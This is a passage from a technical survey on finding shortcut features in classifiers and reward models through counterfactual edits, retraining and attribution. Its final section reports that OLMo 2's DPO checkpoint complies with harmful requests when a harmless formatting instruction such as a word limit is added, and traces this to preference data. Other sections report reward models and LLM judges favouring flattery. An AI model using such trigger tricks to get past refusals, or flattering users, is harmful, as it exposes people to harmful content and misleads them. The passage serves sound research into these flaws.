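where C(24,k) is the number of ways to choose k reviews out of 24. This is the exact form of McNemar's test. The small p-value shows that chance is a poor explanation, but it doesn't measure how much the word matters. The gap between the flip rates does, and here it is 10 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5 to 15.

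A p-value below 0.05 requires at least six discordant inputs. With five, the p-value is 0.06 even if all five flipped under the target edit. As with the z-statistic, checking many candidates calls for a stricter threshold, such as 0.005 for ten tokens.

### Paraphrased questions in BoolQ

Pezeshkpour and colleagues tested the suspected artifact in questions of the form "Is X the same as Y?" by rewording them in two ways. "Is X and Y the same?" keeps the meaning, so no prediction should flip, but 10% did. When the question was changed to "Is X different from Y?", which reverses the meaning, only 23% of the predictions flipped, though all of them should have.

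The first paraphrase can serve as a control for the second. If rewording alone flips about 10% of the answers, the word "different" accounts for only about 13 more percentage points. It would account for 100 if the model understood the question, but the model gave the same answer to most questions and their opposites.

This is good evidence of a fault, but it doesn't identify the cause. The model may have learned to react to the form of the question, as Pezeshkpour and colleagues suspected. Or it may have drawn its answer from the passage and made little use of the question, or never learned how "different" changes a yes-or-no answer. The 10% may overstate how sensitive the model is to harmless rewording, because "Is X and Y the same?" is ungrammatical. "Are X and Y the same?" would have been a less disruptive edit.

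The form of the question also isn't strictly an artifact, since it doesn't predict either answer. The experiment tests whether the model follows the meaning of a question, and a model can fail that test even if its training data contains no misleading correlation.

### Inputs unlike the training data

A common objection to masking and deletion is that the edited inputs are unlike anything the model saw in training, so a changed prediction may have little to do with the missing feature. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photos with the average colour, the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. New models trained on photos edited the same way reached 63.5%. The remaining pixels still contained most of the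 information, so the drop came mainly from the unfamiliar input.

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) find this argument incomplete. They point out that, for one trained model, the prediction clearly changed because the tester replaced the feature. A model trained on such inputs would be a different model.

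Their own objection is that a model's response to an unfamiliar input depends partly on accidents such as the random starting weights, whereas people expect the result to show what the model learned from its data. As an example, they describe a BERT model that learns to classify single words as positive or negative. Masking the word leaves only the mask token, which never occurred among the training examples. The model still produces a prediction for it, and every measure of a word's importance depends on that arbitrary number.

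Both arguments apply most strongly when an edit removes a large part of the input. A control edit that introduces the same unfamiliar element as the test edit answers much of the objection. Pezeshkpour and colleagues masked single words and punctuation marks in tweets, and masking random tokens as a control flipped only 1.8% of predictions, so a mask token alone did not disturb the classifier much. A control can also show that a test is useless. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) blacked out the image regions that LIME, a feature attribution method, had ranked highest for a ResNet-50. Blacking out random regions flipped the predictions about as quickly, because the model was responding to the black squares themselves and often predicted "crossword puzzle" or "maze".

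There are several ways to make the edited inputs less strange:

- Replace the feature with something natural. "Camerawork" is an ordinary word in a film review, and "2/10" is an ordinary rating, although an enthusiastic review that ends in "2/10" is still unusual.
- Choose a gentler way to remove it. Hase and colleagues removed random words from inputs to BERT and RoBERTa in five ways. Accuracy held up best when they used the mask token or stopped the network from attending to the removed words. Replacing the words' embeddings with zeros was up to 10.5 points worse than the mask token. For images, Jain and colleagues used a vision transformer, which processes a picture as a set of patches and can simply leave some out. It usually kept its original prediction even after losing large parts of the image.
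- Train the model on incomplete inputs from the start. Hase and colleagues added a copy of each training text with at least half of its words removed and the label unchanged. This cost 0.7 points of accuracy on average over six datasets, and made the models up to 22.9 points more accurate on incomplete texts.
- Remove the feature from the training data as well, and train a new model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls this expensive but one of the more defensible checks.

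Training on incomplete inputs produces a different model, so it can't help someone debug an existing one. It may also teach the model to guess a label from a few isolated words, the behavior a tester may be trying to detect.

Retraining without the feature has similar limits. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model isn't the one under investigation, and that accuracy may not fall if other features carry the same information. If the original classifier relied on ratings such as "8/10", a classifier retrained without them could learn to use the praise instead and be almost as accurate, so the test wouldn't reveal the original's reliance on ratings. For a single suspected word, a natural replacement with a matched control takes less computation and tests the original classifier.

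### A copyright tag on horse pictures

Some of the clearest results come from images, where a tester can cut out an object and paste it elsewhere. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examines two classifiers for PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photos. One was a neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of model that summarises local patterns in an image and applies a linear rule. Their average precision on horses was almost the same, at 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector model.

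Heatmaps showed that the network used the horse and rider, whereas the Fisher vector model often used the lower left corner of the photo. About a fifth of the horse photos had a copyright tag there or along the bottom edge, which nobody had noticed when the benchmark was set up. Lapuschkin and colleagues then removed the tag from a horse photo, and the Fisher vector model no longer recognised the horse. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the model classified it as a horse.

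They call such a model a "Clever Hans" predictor, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that the horse relied on the facial expressions of the people questioning it.

Removing and adding the tag produced opposite effects, which is much stronger evidence than either edit alone. Damage to the photo might explain why the model stopped recognising a horse, but it is unlikely to explain why the model mistook a car for one. The neural network's prediction barely changed when the tag was removed, so the edit had not made the horse unrecognisable. Pasting different text into the same corner would test whether the model needed this particular tag. The experiment consists of individual examples, so it gives no flip rate for the horse photos as a whole.

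The neural network had its own artifact. It required square images, so the researchers had filled the margins of each photo by repeating its border pixels. For aeroplanes this usually produced plain blue strips, which the network had learned to use. Filling the margins differently strongly affected its output. Because the artifact came from preparing the images, someone who inspected only the original photos would not have found it.

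### Swapped backgrounds

Replacing a photo's background does more damage than removing a tag because the background covers most of the photo, so the control matters more. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) cut objects out of ImageNet photos and sorted them into nine broad classes, such as dogs, fish and vehicles. They pasted each object onto a background from a random class and, as a control, onto the background of another photo from its own class. Both versions have rough edges and traces of the old background, but only the control keeps a background typical of the object's class.

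These are the accuracies of two ResNet-50 models, in percent. One learned from all of ImageNet, and the other only from ImageNet photos of the nine classes:

| Training data | Original photos | New background, same class | New background, random class |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of ImageNet | 96.2 | 82.3 | 76.3 |
| Nine classes only | 96.3 | 89.9 | 75.6 |

Compared with the control, accuracy on random backgrounds fell by 6.0 points for the first model and 14.3 points for the second. Without the control, the models would look almost equally dependent on backgrounds, because their accuracy fell by 19.9 and 20.7 points from the original photos. Most of the first model's loss came from cutting and pasting, while most of the second model's came from the misleading background. Across all the models that Xiao and colleagues tested, the fall relative to the control was 6 to 14 points after training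 on ImageNet and 13 to 22 points after training on the nine classes.

These figures are averages over random backgrounds. When Xiao and colleagues searched for the most misleading background for each object, they could make a model predict the background's class for 87.5% of the objects. That is the worst case, so it is weak evidence of how often a background misleads the model in ordinary use.

A model that relies on backgrounds isn't necessarily relying on an artifact, since fish do appear in water. Xiao and colleagues note that people use backgrounds too, especially when an object is blurred.

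Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, replace the two kinds of background with a graded scale. They measure how far apart two classes are by comparing the weights that ten trained classifiers use to recognise them. They then paste objects onto backgrounds at increasing distances from the object's own class. Across 35 models, accuracy fell by about 9 to 19 points from the most similar backgrounds to the most dissimilar. Bersch and colleagues warn against including the accuracy gap between original and composite images in this effect, because pasting itself may cause some of that gap. Pasting should affect accuracy about equally at every distance, so it can't easily explain a steady decline along the scale. The decline also remained after they accounted for the object's size and position and for visible edges around it.

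The average hides differences between backgrounds. As the distance grew, natural scenes mostly made recognition worse, but a smaller group of backgrounds, more often scenes with human surroundings, improved it. The curve also had a different shape when Bersch and colleagues measured distance with a dictionary of word meanings instead of image classifiers.

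## Edits written by generative models

A short program can replace "soundtrack" with "camerawork", but it can't easily remove word overlap between a premise and a hypothesis. If the premise is "The doctor was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis is "The actor paid the doctor", removing the overlap requires rephrasing one of them. The hypothesis could become "A performer gave the physician money", which the premise must still imply. Removing flattery or vagueness from a language model's responses also requires rephrasing. Researchers now often use language models for this rewriting, whose fluent text looks more natural than masked or shortened text.

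A fluent rewrite can change too much. The new hypothesis about the performer overlaps less with the premise, but it also requires knowing that an actor is a performer. If a model becomes less confident that the premise implies the hypothesis, either change could be the reason. A rewriter may also change which label is correct, keep the pattern in different words, or fix spelling without being asked.

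*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) includes an IMDB example in which GPT-4o had to make a negative review positive. It changed "the worst movie" to "the best movie" but left the reviewer's rating of 2 in place. The result happens to be a counter-evidence example for ratings. If GPT-4o had also raised the rating, as some of Kaushik and colleagues' workers did, the edit would have tested the prose and the rating together.

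An edit can also keep the suspected feature and change the correct label, as when Kaushik and colleagues' workers rewrote SNLI premises. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* uses GPT-5-mini to make such edits for hypotheses that contain suspicious word pairs. For the hypothesis "The boys are outside", the model adds "inside" to a premise about boys on a trampoline, which changes the label from entailment to contradiction. Two language models must accept each edit.

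A small model trained on SNLI got 81.6% of the 936 original and edited examples right, but it got both examples right in only 63.5% of the 468 pairs. These figures imply that in nearly every failed pair it got exactly one example wrong, as it would if it gave both versions the same label. The method works because the artifact is in one sentence and the edit is in the other. Word overlap involves both sentences, so a test of overlap usually has to remove the pattern and preserve the label.

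### UNMASK: patterns that a program can check

*UNMASK* automates this kind of test. For MNLI, GPT-4o reads 5,000 training examples without their labels, in batches of 40, and proposes up to five patterns per batch, which produced 625 candidates. Each comes with a line of Python code that returns true or false for any pair of sentences. For example, one line returns true if the number of words the two sentences share is more than half the length of the shorter one. A second model, Qwen3-32B, checks the code against the pattern's description, and GPT-4o repairs faulty lines. Removing duplicates and failures left 172 patterns.

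Writing a pattern as code makes it easy to count the pattern and verify that it has been removed, but the pattern's description in words can still mislead. For example, the pattern called "contradictory absolute terms" matches whenever exactly one of the sentences contains "never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere", whether or not the sentences contradict each other. Patterns of topic or style are hard to write as code, and *UNMASK* can't find them.

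The next stage looks for patterns that go with a label, using the odds ratio, which is the odds of the label among examples with the pattern divided by the odds among examples without it. On 70% of the examples, a pattern must have an odds ratio of at least 1.5 and be statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. It must then pass again on the other 30%. The final ten patterns are selected using a score based on the odds ratio, how common the pattern is and how well it predicts the label.

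The largest odds ratio, 10.01, is for pairs with "always", "all" or "every" in the premise and "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis, which tend to be contradictions. This estimate is based on very little data. The published figures correspond to about five contradictions among six matching pairs, out of 1,500 held-out pairs with 500 contradictions, which gives (5/1) / (495/999) ≈ 10.

The next step is the first to use the classifier. It screens for patterns whose associated label the classifier predicts too often on counter-evidence examples. All ten patterns passed this screen for both BERT and RoBERTa, including those that later failed, so it removed nothing. Pairs that share many words may also resemble entailed pairs in other ways, and the screen can't show whether the shared words or these other similarities cause the excess predictions.

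The final test uses rewrites:

1. Take training examples that have the pattern and its associated label.
2. Ask GPT-4o to remove the pattern, keep the relationship between the sentences, and avoid simply swapping in synonyms.
3. Run the code to confirm that the pattern is gone.
4. Ask Qwen3-32B to label the new pair without telling it the intended label, and reject the rewrite if the labels differ. GPT-4o then gets feedback and tries again.
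5. Calculate the change in the classifier's probability for the associated label y:

Δp = p(y | rewrite) − p(y | original)

*UNMASK* concludes that the classifier uses a pattern if the probability falls by more than 3 percentage points on average and the fall is significant at the 1% level. An entire run on MNLI costs about $10 in fees for the language models. These are six of the ten results:

| Pattern and associated label | Odds ratio | Pairs tested | Average change for BERT, points | Confirmed on BERT | Confirmed on RoBERTa |
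|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words (entailment) | 3.49 | 106 | −15.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Over half the words shared (entailment) | 3.18 | 188 | −13.2 | Yes | Yes |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise (neutral) | 3.26 | 93 | −11.1 | Yes | Yes |
| Negation in hypothesis (contradiction) | 2.86 | 421 | −7.9 | Yes | Yes |
| "All" or "no" words with opposite meanings (contradiction) | 8.05 | 47 | −10.1 | Yes | No |
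| "Always" or "every" in premise, "never" or "no" in hypothesis (contradiction) | 10.01 | 27 | −7.4 | No | No |

The test confirmed nine of the ten patterns on BERT and six on RoBERTa, with the same results in three training runs of each model. Some of these patterns reflect the same artifact. Three of the ten measure word overlap, six involve negations or words such as "always", and one measures length.

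*UNMASK* cites the pattern with the odds ratio of 10 as proof that a model doesn't necessarily use a strong correlation in the data. That is true, but this pattern is a poor example. BERT's probability fell by 7.4 points, almost as much as for negation, which passed because it had 421 pairs while this pattern had 27. The 95% confidence interval for this pattern runs from a fall of about 17 points to a rise of about 2, so the experiment doesn't show whether BERT uses it.

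### Why the effects may be too large

A graduate-level reviewer checked 100 accepted rewrites, half from MNLI and half from CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not. The label was still correct for 94 of them, 49 of 50 from CivilComments and 45 of 50 from MNLI. The errors were mostly subtle, such as changing "never" to "rarely", which can turn a contradiction into a neutral pair.

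Even a few such errors matter because they all bias the result in the same direction. If 10% of the rewrites turned contradictions into neutral pairs, a perfect classifier's probability for "contradiction" would correctly fall from nearly 1 to nearly 0 on those pairs. This would lower the average by about 10 points, as much as some of the effects in the table. This estimate is pessimistic because the reviewer counted all five borderline cases as failures. But five audited rewrites per pattern are too few to tell which patterns the problem affects most.

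The originals may also have an advantage because the classifier saw them in training. Comparing them with control rewrites that keep the pattern could measure this advantage, but *UNMASK* compares each rewrite only with its original.

RoBERTa is a partial control because it received the same rewrites. For three of the contradiction patterns, its average change was below 3 points, while BERT's was between 6.7 and 10.1. If damaged labels had caused the change in BERT's results, RoBERTa's should have changed too, since it is the more accurate model. This is fairly good evidence that BERT uses these three patterns. For word overlap, both models' results changed, so the comparison can't rule out that the rewrites were harder to understand, but HANS provides separate evidence about word overlap.

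Removing several patterns at once also leads to overestimates. When an example contains several of the ten patterns, GPT-4o removes as many as it can in one rewrite, and each removed pattern gets credit for the whole change. On CivilComments, all ten patterns passed with this joint removal, including interjections, for which BERT's probability for "toxic" fell by 24.3 points. When GPT-4o removed only the interjections, the effect was no longer significant (p = 0.068). The MNLI results all come from joint removal, so they are upper limits for the individual patterns, as *UNMASK* acknowledges.

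### The null result on sentiment

*UNMASK* also ran the procedure on IMDB and on SST-2, a set of short sentences from film reviews. The ten patterns for each dataset were mostly lists of sentiment words, such as "stupid", "crap" and "terrible" for negative reviews. Eight patterns on IMDB and five on SST-2 had enough examples to test, and none passed. The average change was 0.67 points on IMDB and 0.26 on SST-2.

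The paper treats this as the correct answer, because sentiment words express a review's label and so aren't a shortcut. One appendix adds that the models have learned to ignore these correlations. But the classifier is 92% accurate on IMDB, which seems hard to achieve without using words like "terrible".

The edits could hardly have shown that the classifier relies on sentiment words. GPT-4o had to remove the listed words and keep the review negative, so other negative expressions had to remain or be added. For example, it might turn "a terrible film with a stupid script" into "a film I regret watching, with a script that goes nowhere". A classifier that depends entirely on sentiment words could still predict "negative" from "regret". IMDB reviews also average 231 tokens, so most contain many other clues. The null result shows only that the classifier doesn't need these particular words when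 other signs of the same sentiment are present.

Testing reliance on "terrible" itself would take counter-evidence examples, such as "I felt terrible when it ended, because I wanted another hour".

The results on CivilComments also conflict with the paper's explanation. "Idiot" and "stupid" express toxicity about as directly as "terrible" expresses disapproval, so by the same reasoning they shouldn't count as a shortcut. Yet derogatory terms had the largest effect, a fall of 66.8 points for BERT. The test therefore doesn't reliably separate artifacts from legitimate evidence.

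The IMDB classifier may still have artifacts despite the null result, because the procedure can only rule out the patterns it tests. None of the ten IMDB patterns concerns numerical ratings, which both Ross and colleagues and Pezeshkpour and colleagues found to influence classifiers trained on those reviews.

### RATE: comparing rewrites with rewrites of rewrites

A tester can measure how much an edit raises or lowers a reward model's score, so small side effects of the rewriter matter more. Reber and colleagues observed that GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos, whatever it is asked to change. If a reward model penalizes typos, any rewrite of a response that contains them will gain points from the corrections.

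Their method, RATE, rewrites each response twice. To measure the effect of a positive tone, GPT-4o first reverses the tone of a response and then reverses it back. RATE compares the two rewrites with each other and ignores the original's score. If Re(y, 1) is a rewrite of y with the attribute, Re(y, 0) is one without it, and R is the reward, the estimated effect is

- for a response that has the attribute: R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0))
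- for a response that lacks it: R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0))

Suppose a reward model gives every response 5 points, adds 1 for a positive tone and subtracts 2 for typos. The true effect of a positive tone is 1. The originals contain typos, and the rewriter always corrects them:

| Original tone | Score of original | Score of first rewrite | Score of second rewrite | Estimate from one rewrite | RATE's estimate |
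|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 3 | 6 (positive) | 5 (negative) | 6 − 3 = 3 | 6 − 5 = 1 |
| Positive | 4 | 5 (negative) | 6 (positive) | 4 − 5 = −1 | 6 − 5 = 1 |

The true effect is 1, but with one rewrite, the estimate is 3 for the negative response and −1 for the positive response. In a dataset with equal numbers of each, these errors would happen to cancel. If 80% of the originals were negative, the average would be 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × (−1) = 2.2. RATE gives the correct value of 1 in every case.

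The cancellation assumes that the rewriter's side effects do not depend on the direction of the edit, and that the reward model adds their effect to that of the attribute without any interaction. Reber and colleagues prove that RATE's estimates are correct on average under these conditions, but they offer the proof only to show that such cases exist.

The assumption that the rewriter's unintended changes are the same in both directions can easily fail. Suppose the rewriter makes responses longer when it makes them positive and shorter when it makes them negative, and the reward model gives half a point for the extra length. Both of RATE's rewrites are free of typos, but one is longer, so RATE estimates the effect of tone as 1.5 instead of 1. More rounds of rewriting wouldn't help, because the length would change each time along with the tone.

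A different error occurs when attributes interact. If tone affects a reward model's scores only in responses without typos, RATE will still find an effect of tone for responses with typos, because it tests only corrected text. That result holds for text in GPT-4o's style but not for the original responses.

### Checking the reward model against people

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) uses double rewriting to test five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user, and vagueness. For each feature, GPT-4o produced pairs of responses to 100 questions, one response with more of the feature and one with less. Three people then chose the better response in each pair by majority vote.

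If a reward model scores responses with lists higher, the change in score can't show whether the model learned an artifact or what readers want. Human judgments help distinguish the two, so Bharadwaj and colleagues report two numbers. Skew is the share of pairs in which the model gives the higher score to the response with more of the feature. Miscalibration is the share in which the model's choice differs from the human majority's.

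Models preferred the response with a list in 89.5% of pairs, but this rate alone doesn't show a strong bias, because people usually preferred the list too. The four reward models disagreed with people in only about 15% of these pairs, compared with more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness. Across all five features, models disagreed with the human majority 39.4% of the time.

Reward models chose the flattering response about as often as people did, but disagreed with people on which response was better in a substantial share of pairs. Three language models acting as judges had a clearer bias toward flattery, choosing the flattering response in roughly 75–85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people.

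With 100 pairs per feature, each rate for a single model has a margin of error of up to ten percentage points either way. People also normally disagree on some pairs, particularly close ones, so a perfect model might not score zero on miscalibration.

The rewrites don't always change only one feature. In the published example for length, "Regular exercise improves cardiovascular health" becomes a sentence about jogging "for at least 30 minutes daily", "muscular fortification" and cortisol levels. The new version is longer, but it also has more detail and more jargon, and a preference for it could come from any of the three. Double rewriting can't separate them because they increase together whenever the rewriter lengthens the text.

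To find the source of these preferences, Bharadwaj and colleagues counted the features in 2,500 examples from the reward models' training data. When only one of two responses had a list, the one with the list was preferred 65.5% of the time. The figure for jargon was 54.4%. A model could have learned to prefer lists from such data, but the imbalance for jargon is slight compared with the models' strong preference for it.

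### Testing an explanation in both directions

RATE needs someone to name the attribute first. RewardExplainer, by He and colleagues, instead starts from two responses to the same prompt that received different scores. A language model generates behaviours that might explain the difference, such as "directly answers the question before providing additional context". A second language model then adds the behaviour to the lower-scored response, which should raise its score, and removes it from the higher-scored response, which should lower its score.

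Requiring the score to rise when a behaviour is added and fall when it is removed protects against a rewriter that always improves the text. If its corrections raise every score, an irrelevant behaviour will pass the first test but fail the second. But the same corrections can hide a real preference. In the example with typos, removing the positive tone raised the score from 4 to 5, so an explanation based on tone would have failed even though it was true.

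The table gives the share of explanations that passed, in percent, for a reward model called FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1. The baseline in the top row picks from a fixed list of attributes. He and colleagues trained the explainer in the bottom row to favour explanations that had passed both tests and avoid ones that hadn't:

| Source of explanations | Adding raised the score | Removing lowered the score | Both |
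|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of attributes | 27.4 | 28.3 | 21.1 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 43.5 | 35.6 |
| Trained explainer (Qwen3-4B) | 65.3 | 58.6 | 48.4 |

An explanation can sound convincing without being true of the reward model, and almost two-thirds of GPT-4o's explanations failed at least one test. Just over a third passed both, compared with the roughly 20% expected if the tests were unrelated (0.456 × 0.435). Explanations that passed one test were therefore much more likely to pass the other, which suggests that the tests measure something in common. Training helped, but about half of the time the trained explainer was still wrong or its edits were inadequate.

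An explanation can pass a test based on edits for the wrong reason. One prompt asks why cattle can fly. The lower-scored response says that cattle "have wings or the ability to fly" but aren't naturally capable of flight. To make it answer directly, the rewriter put "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start, and the score rose from 0.30 to 3.03. The edit moved the answer to the front, but it also made a muddled answer clear and correct. Removing directness from the better response mainly moved the answer to the end, and the score fell from 7.06 to 5.75. That smaller change is the better estimate of how much directness affects the reward model's score.

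Two language models rated the quality of such rewrites, including whether they preserved unrelated content, and their average ratings were above 9 out of 10. The cattle example comes from the same evaluation, so a high rating doesn't guarantee that only one thing has changed.

A behaviour that passes both tests isn't necessarily an artifact. Directness, for example, is usually a virtue. He et al. generated explanations for 50 pairs scored by another reward model, RM-Mistral-7B. After filtering, they identified six behaviours that might raise scores without improving the content. These included more decisive wording, such as "you should expect" in place of "you can expect", and precise statements of uncertainty, such as "with roughly 80–90% confidence". Whether either is a fault depends on the context. For example, a confidence range is helpful if it is justified but misleading if the model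 made it up.

*Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (2026), by Atticus Wang, Iván Arcuschin and Arthur Conmy, also doesn't use a fixed list. According to He and colleagues, it uses language models to repeatedly propose and test possible biases. The aim is to identify biases of the reward model itself, whereas RewardExplainer trains a reusable model that explains individual pairs of responses.

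### Generated image edits

Image generators can make changes that cutting and pasting can't, such as changing hair colour, and can do so without leaving visible edges. Most methods search for a change that flips a classifier's prediction, much as Ross and colleagues' program does for text. A person then compares the original and edited images and tries to name the difference.

If an edit changes several things at once, it doesn't show which change flipped the classifier's prediction. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a classifier for blond hair trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photos in which blond hair is correlated with being female and wearing heavy makeup. Some fast methods move an image's internal representation straight towards the classifier's other answer, which can change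 the hair, makeup and apparent gender together. Older methods that adjust the image step by step are slower, and can produce a noise pattern that fools the classifier without any meaningful change to the image.

Bender and colleagues try to change one thing at a time. Their method, DiDAE, uses an existing image model to convert a photo into a vector z, and a dictionary of directions in the space of such vectors. An edit moves the vector along a single direction v_k:

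z′ = z + δ_k v_k

where δ_k is the size of the step. An image generator then turns z′ back into a picture. If one direction corresponds to hair colour and another to makeup, the tester can change each separately and see which one flips the prediction. No search is needed, and the paper reports speeds up to 2,000 times those of earlier methods.

The method can also rank directions by how often an edit along them flips a given classifier's prediction. Bender and colleagues applied it to a classifier that distinguishes railway freight cars from passenger cars, using a public dictionary of 6,144 directions. The most active direction in these photos was one for trains in general, which doesn't help tell the two kinds of car apart. The top directions by flips were the shape of the car body, which is legitimate evidence, followed by rail tracks and graffiti. An earlier study had reported graffiti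 as a spurious feature of freight cars, but the tracks were a new finding. Edits along the track direction flipped 40 predictions.

The automatic names of the directions were unreliable. The directions named "bin" and "travelling" changed the car body, and "tracks" meant a central view down a receding track rather than rails anywhere in the picture. Someone who read only the names could have dismissed a real artifact or reported a false one, so a person still has to look at the images before and after the edit.

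Moving along a single direction can still change more than one attribute. If the image model represents blond hair and makeup in nearly the same way, one direction will alter both. The generator may make this worse, since it learned to draw faces from photos in which the two occur together. DiDAE can align its directions with labelled attributes, which should help separate hair colour from makeup, but someone must first think of those attributes and label them. Directions found without labels can reveal something unexpected, such as the view down the track, but they aren't guaranteed to be meaningful.

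## Changing the training data and retraining

If replacing "soundtrack" with "camerawork" flips a classifier's predictions, the classifier relies on "soundtrack". But if it is built on BERT, the edit doesn't show whether the reliance comes from the 95 positive reviews that mention a soundtrack or from BERT's earlier training. To find out whether those reviews are responsible, one can remove them, train a new classifier on the rest and repeat the edits.

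This experiment also needs a control, because removing any 95 positive reviews might make the new classifier less likely to answer "positive", whatever words the reviews contain. The control is a classifier trained on the original data minus 95 positive reviews that don't mention a soundtrack. Ideally, one would repeat both runs several times, since two models trained on the same data can differ by chance.

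Murray and colleagues knew exactly what text to remove when they fine-tuned a model without Tulu-3's closing phrase. Usually nobody knows which examples are responsible for a behaviour, so researchers have to use an attribution method to find candidates. If the behaviour persists after retraining without them, the method may have picked the wrong examples, or no small set of examples may be responsible.

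### A formatting instruction that weakens refusals

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) publishes the training data for its open language model OLMo 2, along with checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different stages of training. Researchers can therefore change one stage of training and compare the result with the official model.

Two of the stages matter here. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example responses. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), each training example is a prompt with an accepted and a rejected response, and training makes the accepted one more likely relative to the rejected one. OLMo 2's DPO data has 378,341 such pairs. Language models from a pool of 20 wrote the responses, and GPT-4o graded them. The highest-graded response became the accepted one, and one of the others, picked at random, became the rejected one.

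Xiao and Aranguri (2026) report in *Probe-Based Data Attribution* that the DPO checkpoint complies with some harmful requests when the prompt also contains a harmless formatting instruction, such as a word limit. It usually refuses the same requests without the instruction, and the SFT checkpoint refuses nearly all of them either way. Editing the input to add the instruction shows that the DPO checkpoint's refusals depend on a feature that should not affect them.

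To measure the effect, they took 120 prompts of this kind from a collection of real conversations with chatbots and sampled 100 responses to each. GPT-5-mini judged which responses were harmful, and a person agreed with 90.6% of its verdicts in a sample of 500. After DPO on the unmodified data, 7.63% of responses were harmful, but the rate varied widely between prompts. In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, a later account of the same work, one request had a compliance rate of 0% without a word limit and 95% with one. The effect was stronger in the larger version of OLMo 2, which complied about 25% of the time.

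### Scoring the preference pairs

To trace the behaviour to training data, Xiao and Aranguri compare activations, the vectors a network computes as it processes text. Let ā(p, r) be the average activation in one layer over the tokens of response r to prompt p. For a prompt that the two checkpoints answer differently, the behaviour vector is

v_behaviour = ā(p, r₁) − ā(p, r₀)

where r₁ is the DPO checkpoint's response and r₀ is the SFT checkpoint's. For a training pair d with prompt p_d, accepted response r⁺ and rejected response r⁻, the vector is

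v_d = ā(p_d, r⁺) − ā(p_d, r⁻)

All these activations come from the SFT checkpoint, so the vectors are directly comparable. The pair's score is the cosine similarity between v_behaviour and v_d.

As an invented example, suppose activations had only two entries. The first is higher when a response complies, and the second is higher when it is longer. If the behaviour vector is (3, 1), three possible training pairs score as follows:

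| Training pair | v_d | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted response complies at length, rejected one refuses briefly | (2, 1) | 0.99 |
| Both comply, and the accepted response is longer | (0, 2) | 0.32 |
| Accepted response refuses briefly, rejected one complies at length | (−2, −1) | −0.99 |

Real activations have thousands of entries, and the highest score in OLMo 2's data was 0.59. Like the embedding scores in instance attribution, this score measures similarity, so a high score doesn't guarantee influence.

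The same vectors can help find behaviours that nobody has named. Xiao and Aranguri calculated the score for every combination of randomly chosen user prompts and training pairs, then clustered prompts and pairs with similar patterns of scores. One cluster contained responses with bold headings, another wordier replies to greetings, and a third harmful requests that only the DPO checkpoint answered. Separate tests confirmed the first two changes. For example, the average number of bold markers per response rose from about 1.1 to 6.1 during DPO.

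According to Goodfire, the researchers first noticed the effect of the formatting instruction in user prompts with a very specific format, although the paper presents it as a discovery made by clustering. They don't claim that clustering alone would have identified it again. The cluster mixed requests that had formatting instructions with general harmful requests, so clustering revealed that DPO had increased harmful compliance, but a person still had to recognise that the formatting instruction was the trigger.

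Once they knew the trigger, Xiao and Aranguri built a diagnostic validation set for it:

1. A language model, Grok, wrote 8,000 harmful requests in 20 categories.
2. Both checkpoints answered each request 100 times with a formatting instruction and 100 times without.
3. GPT-5-mini rated the toxicity of the responses.
4. The researchers kept a request only if the ratings were zero for the SFT checkpoint in both versions and for the DPO checkpoint without the instruction, but not for the DPO checkpoint with it.

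Only 150 requests passed. The three conditions with zero ratings act as controls because they exclude requests that the SFT checkpoint already mishandled and requests that the DPO checkpoint would answer without the instruction.

The average of the 150 behaviour vectors, called the probing vector, was used to rank all the training pairs. Adding it to the SFT checkpoint's activations raised the rate of harmful responses from 0% to 29% on requests with a formatting instruction and barely changed it on requests without one. The vector therefore represents this behaviour rather than harmfulness in general, but the experiment doesn't show which training pairs caused the behaviour.

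### Retraining OLMo 2

In the top-ranked pairs, the prompt typically asked for harmful or explicit content, the accepted response complied and the rejected one refused. GPT-4o had apparently graded compliant responses higher when a refusal would have been better. Xiao and Aranguri removed the top-ranked pairs, or swapped their accepted and rejected responses, and reran the whole DPO stage from the SFT checkpoint.

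They compared the probing vector with three other ways of choosing pairs. One was random. LESS, a gradient-based method, looks for pairs whose gradients resemble those of the 150 diagnostic examples. A model judge ranks pairs by how much more toxic the accepted response is than the rejected one. These are the harmful rates after retraining, in percent, compared with 7.63% for the unmodified data:

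| Pairs chosen by | 3,000 removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed | 3,000 swapped | 12,000 swapped | 30,000 swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.78 | 8.18 | 6.67 | 7.68 | 5.16 | 4.96 |
| LESS | 3.75 | 3.10 | 5.78 | 6.71 | 2.57 | 2.51 |
| Model judge | 3.48 | 3.90 | 3.61 | 6.89 | 4.63 | 3.73 |
| Probing vector | 5.13 | 3.30 | 2.86 | 6.38 | 6.33 | 1.66 |

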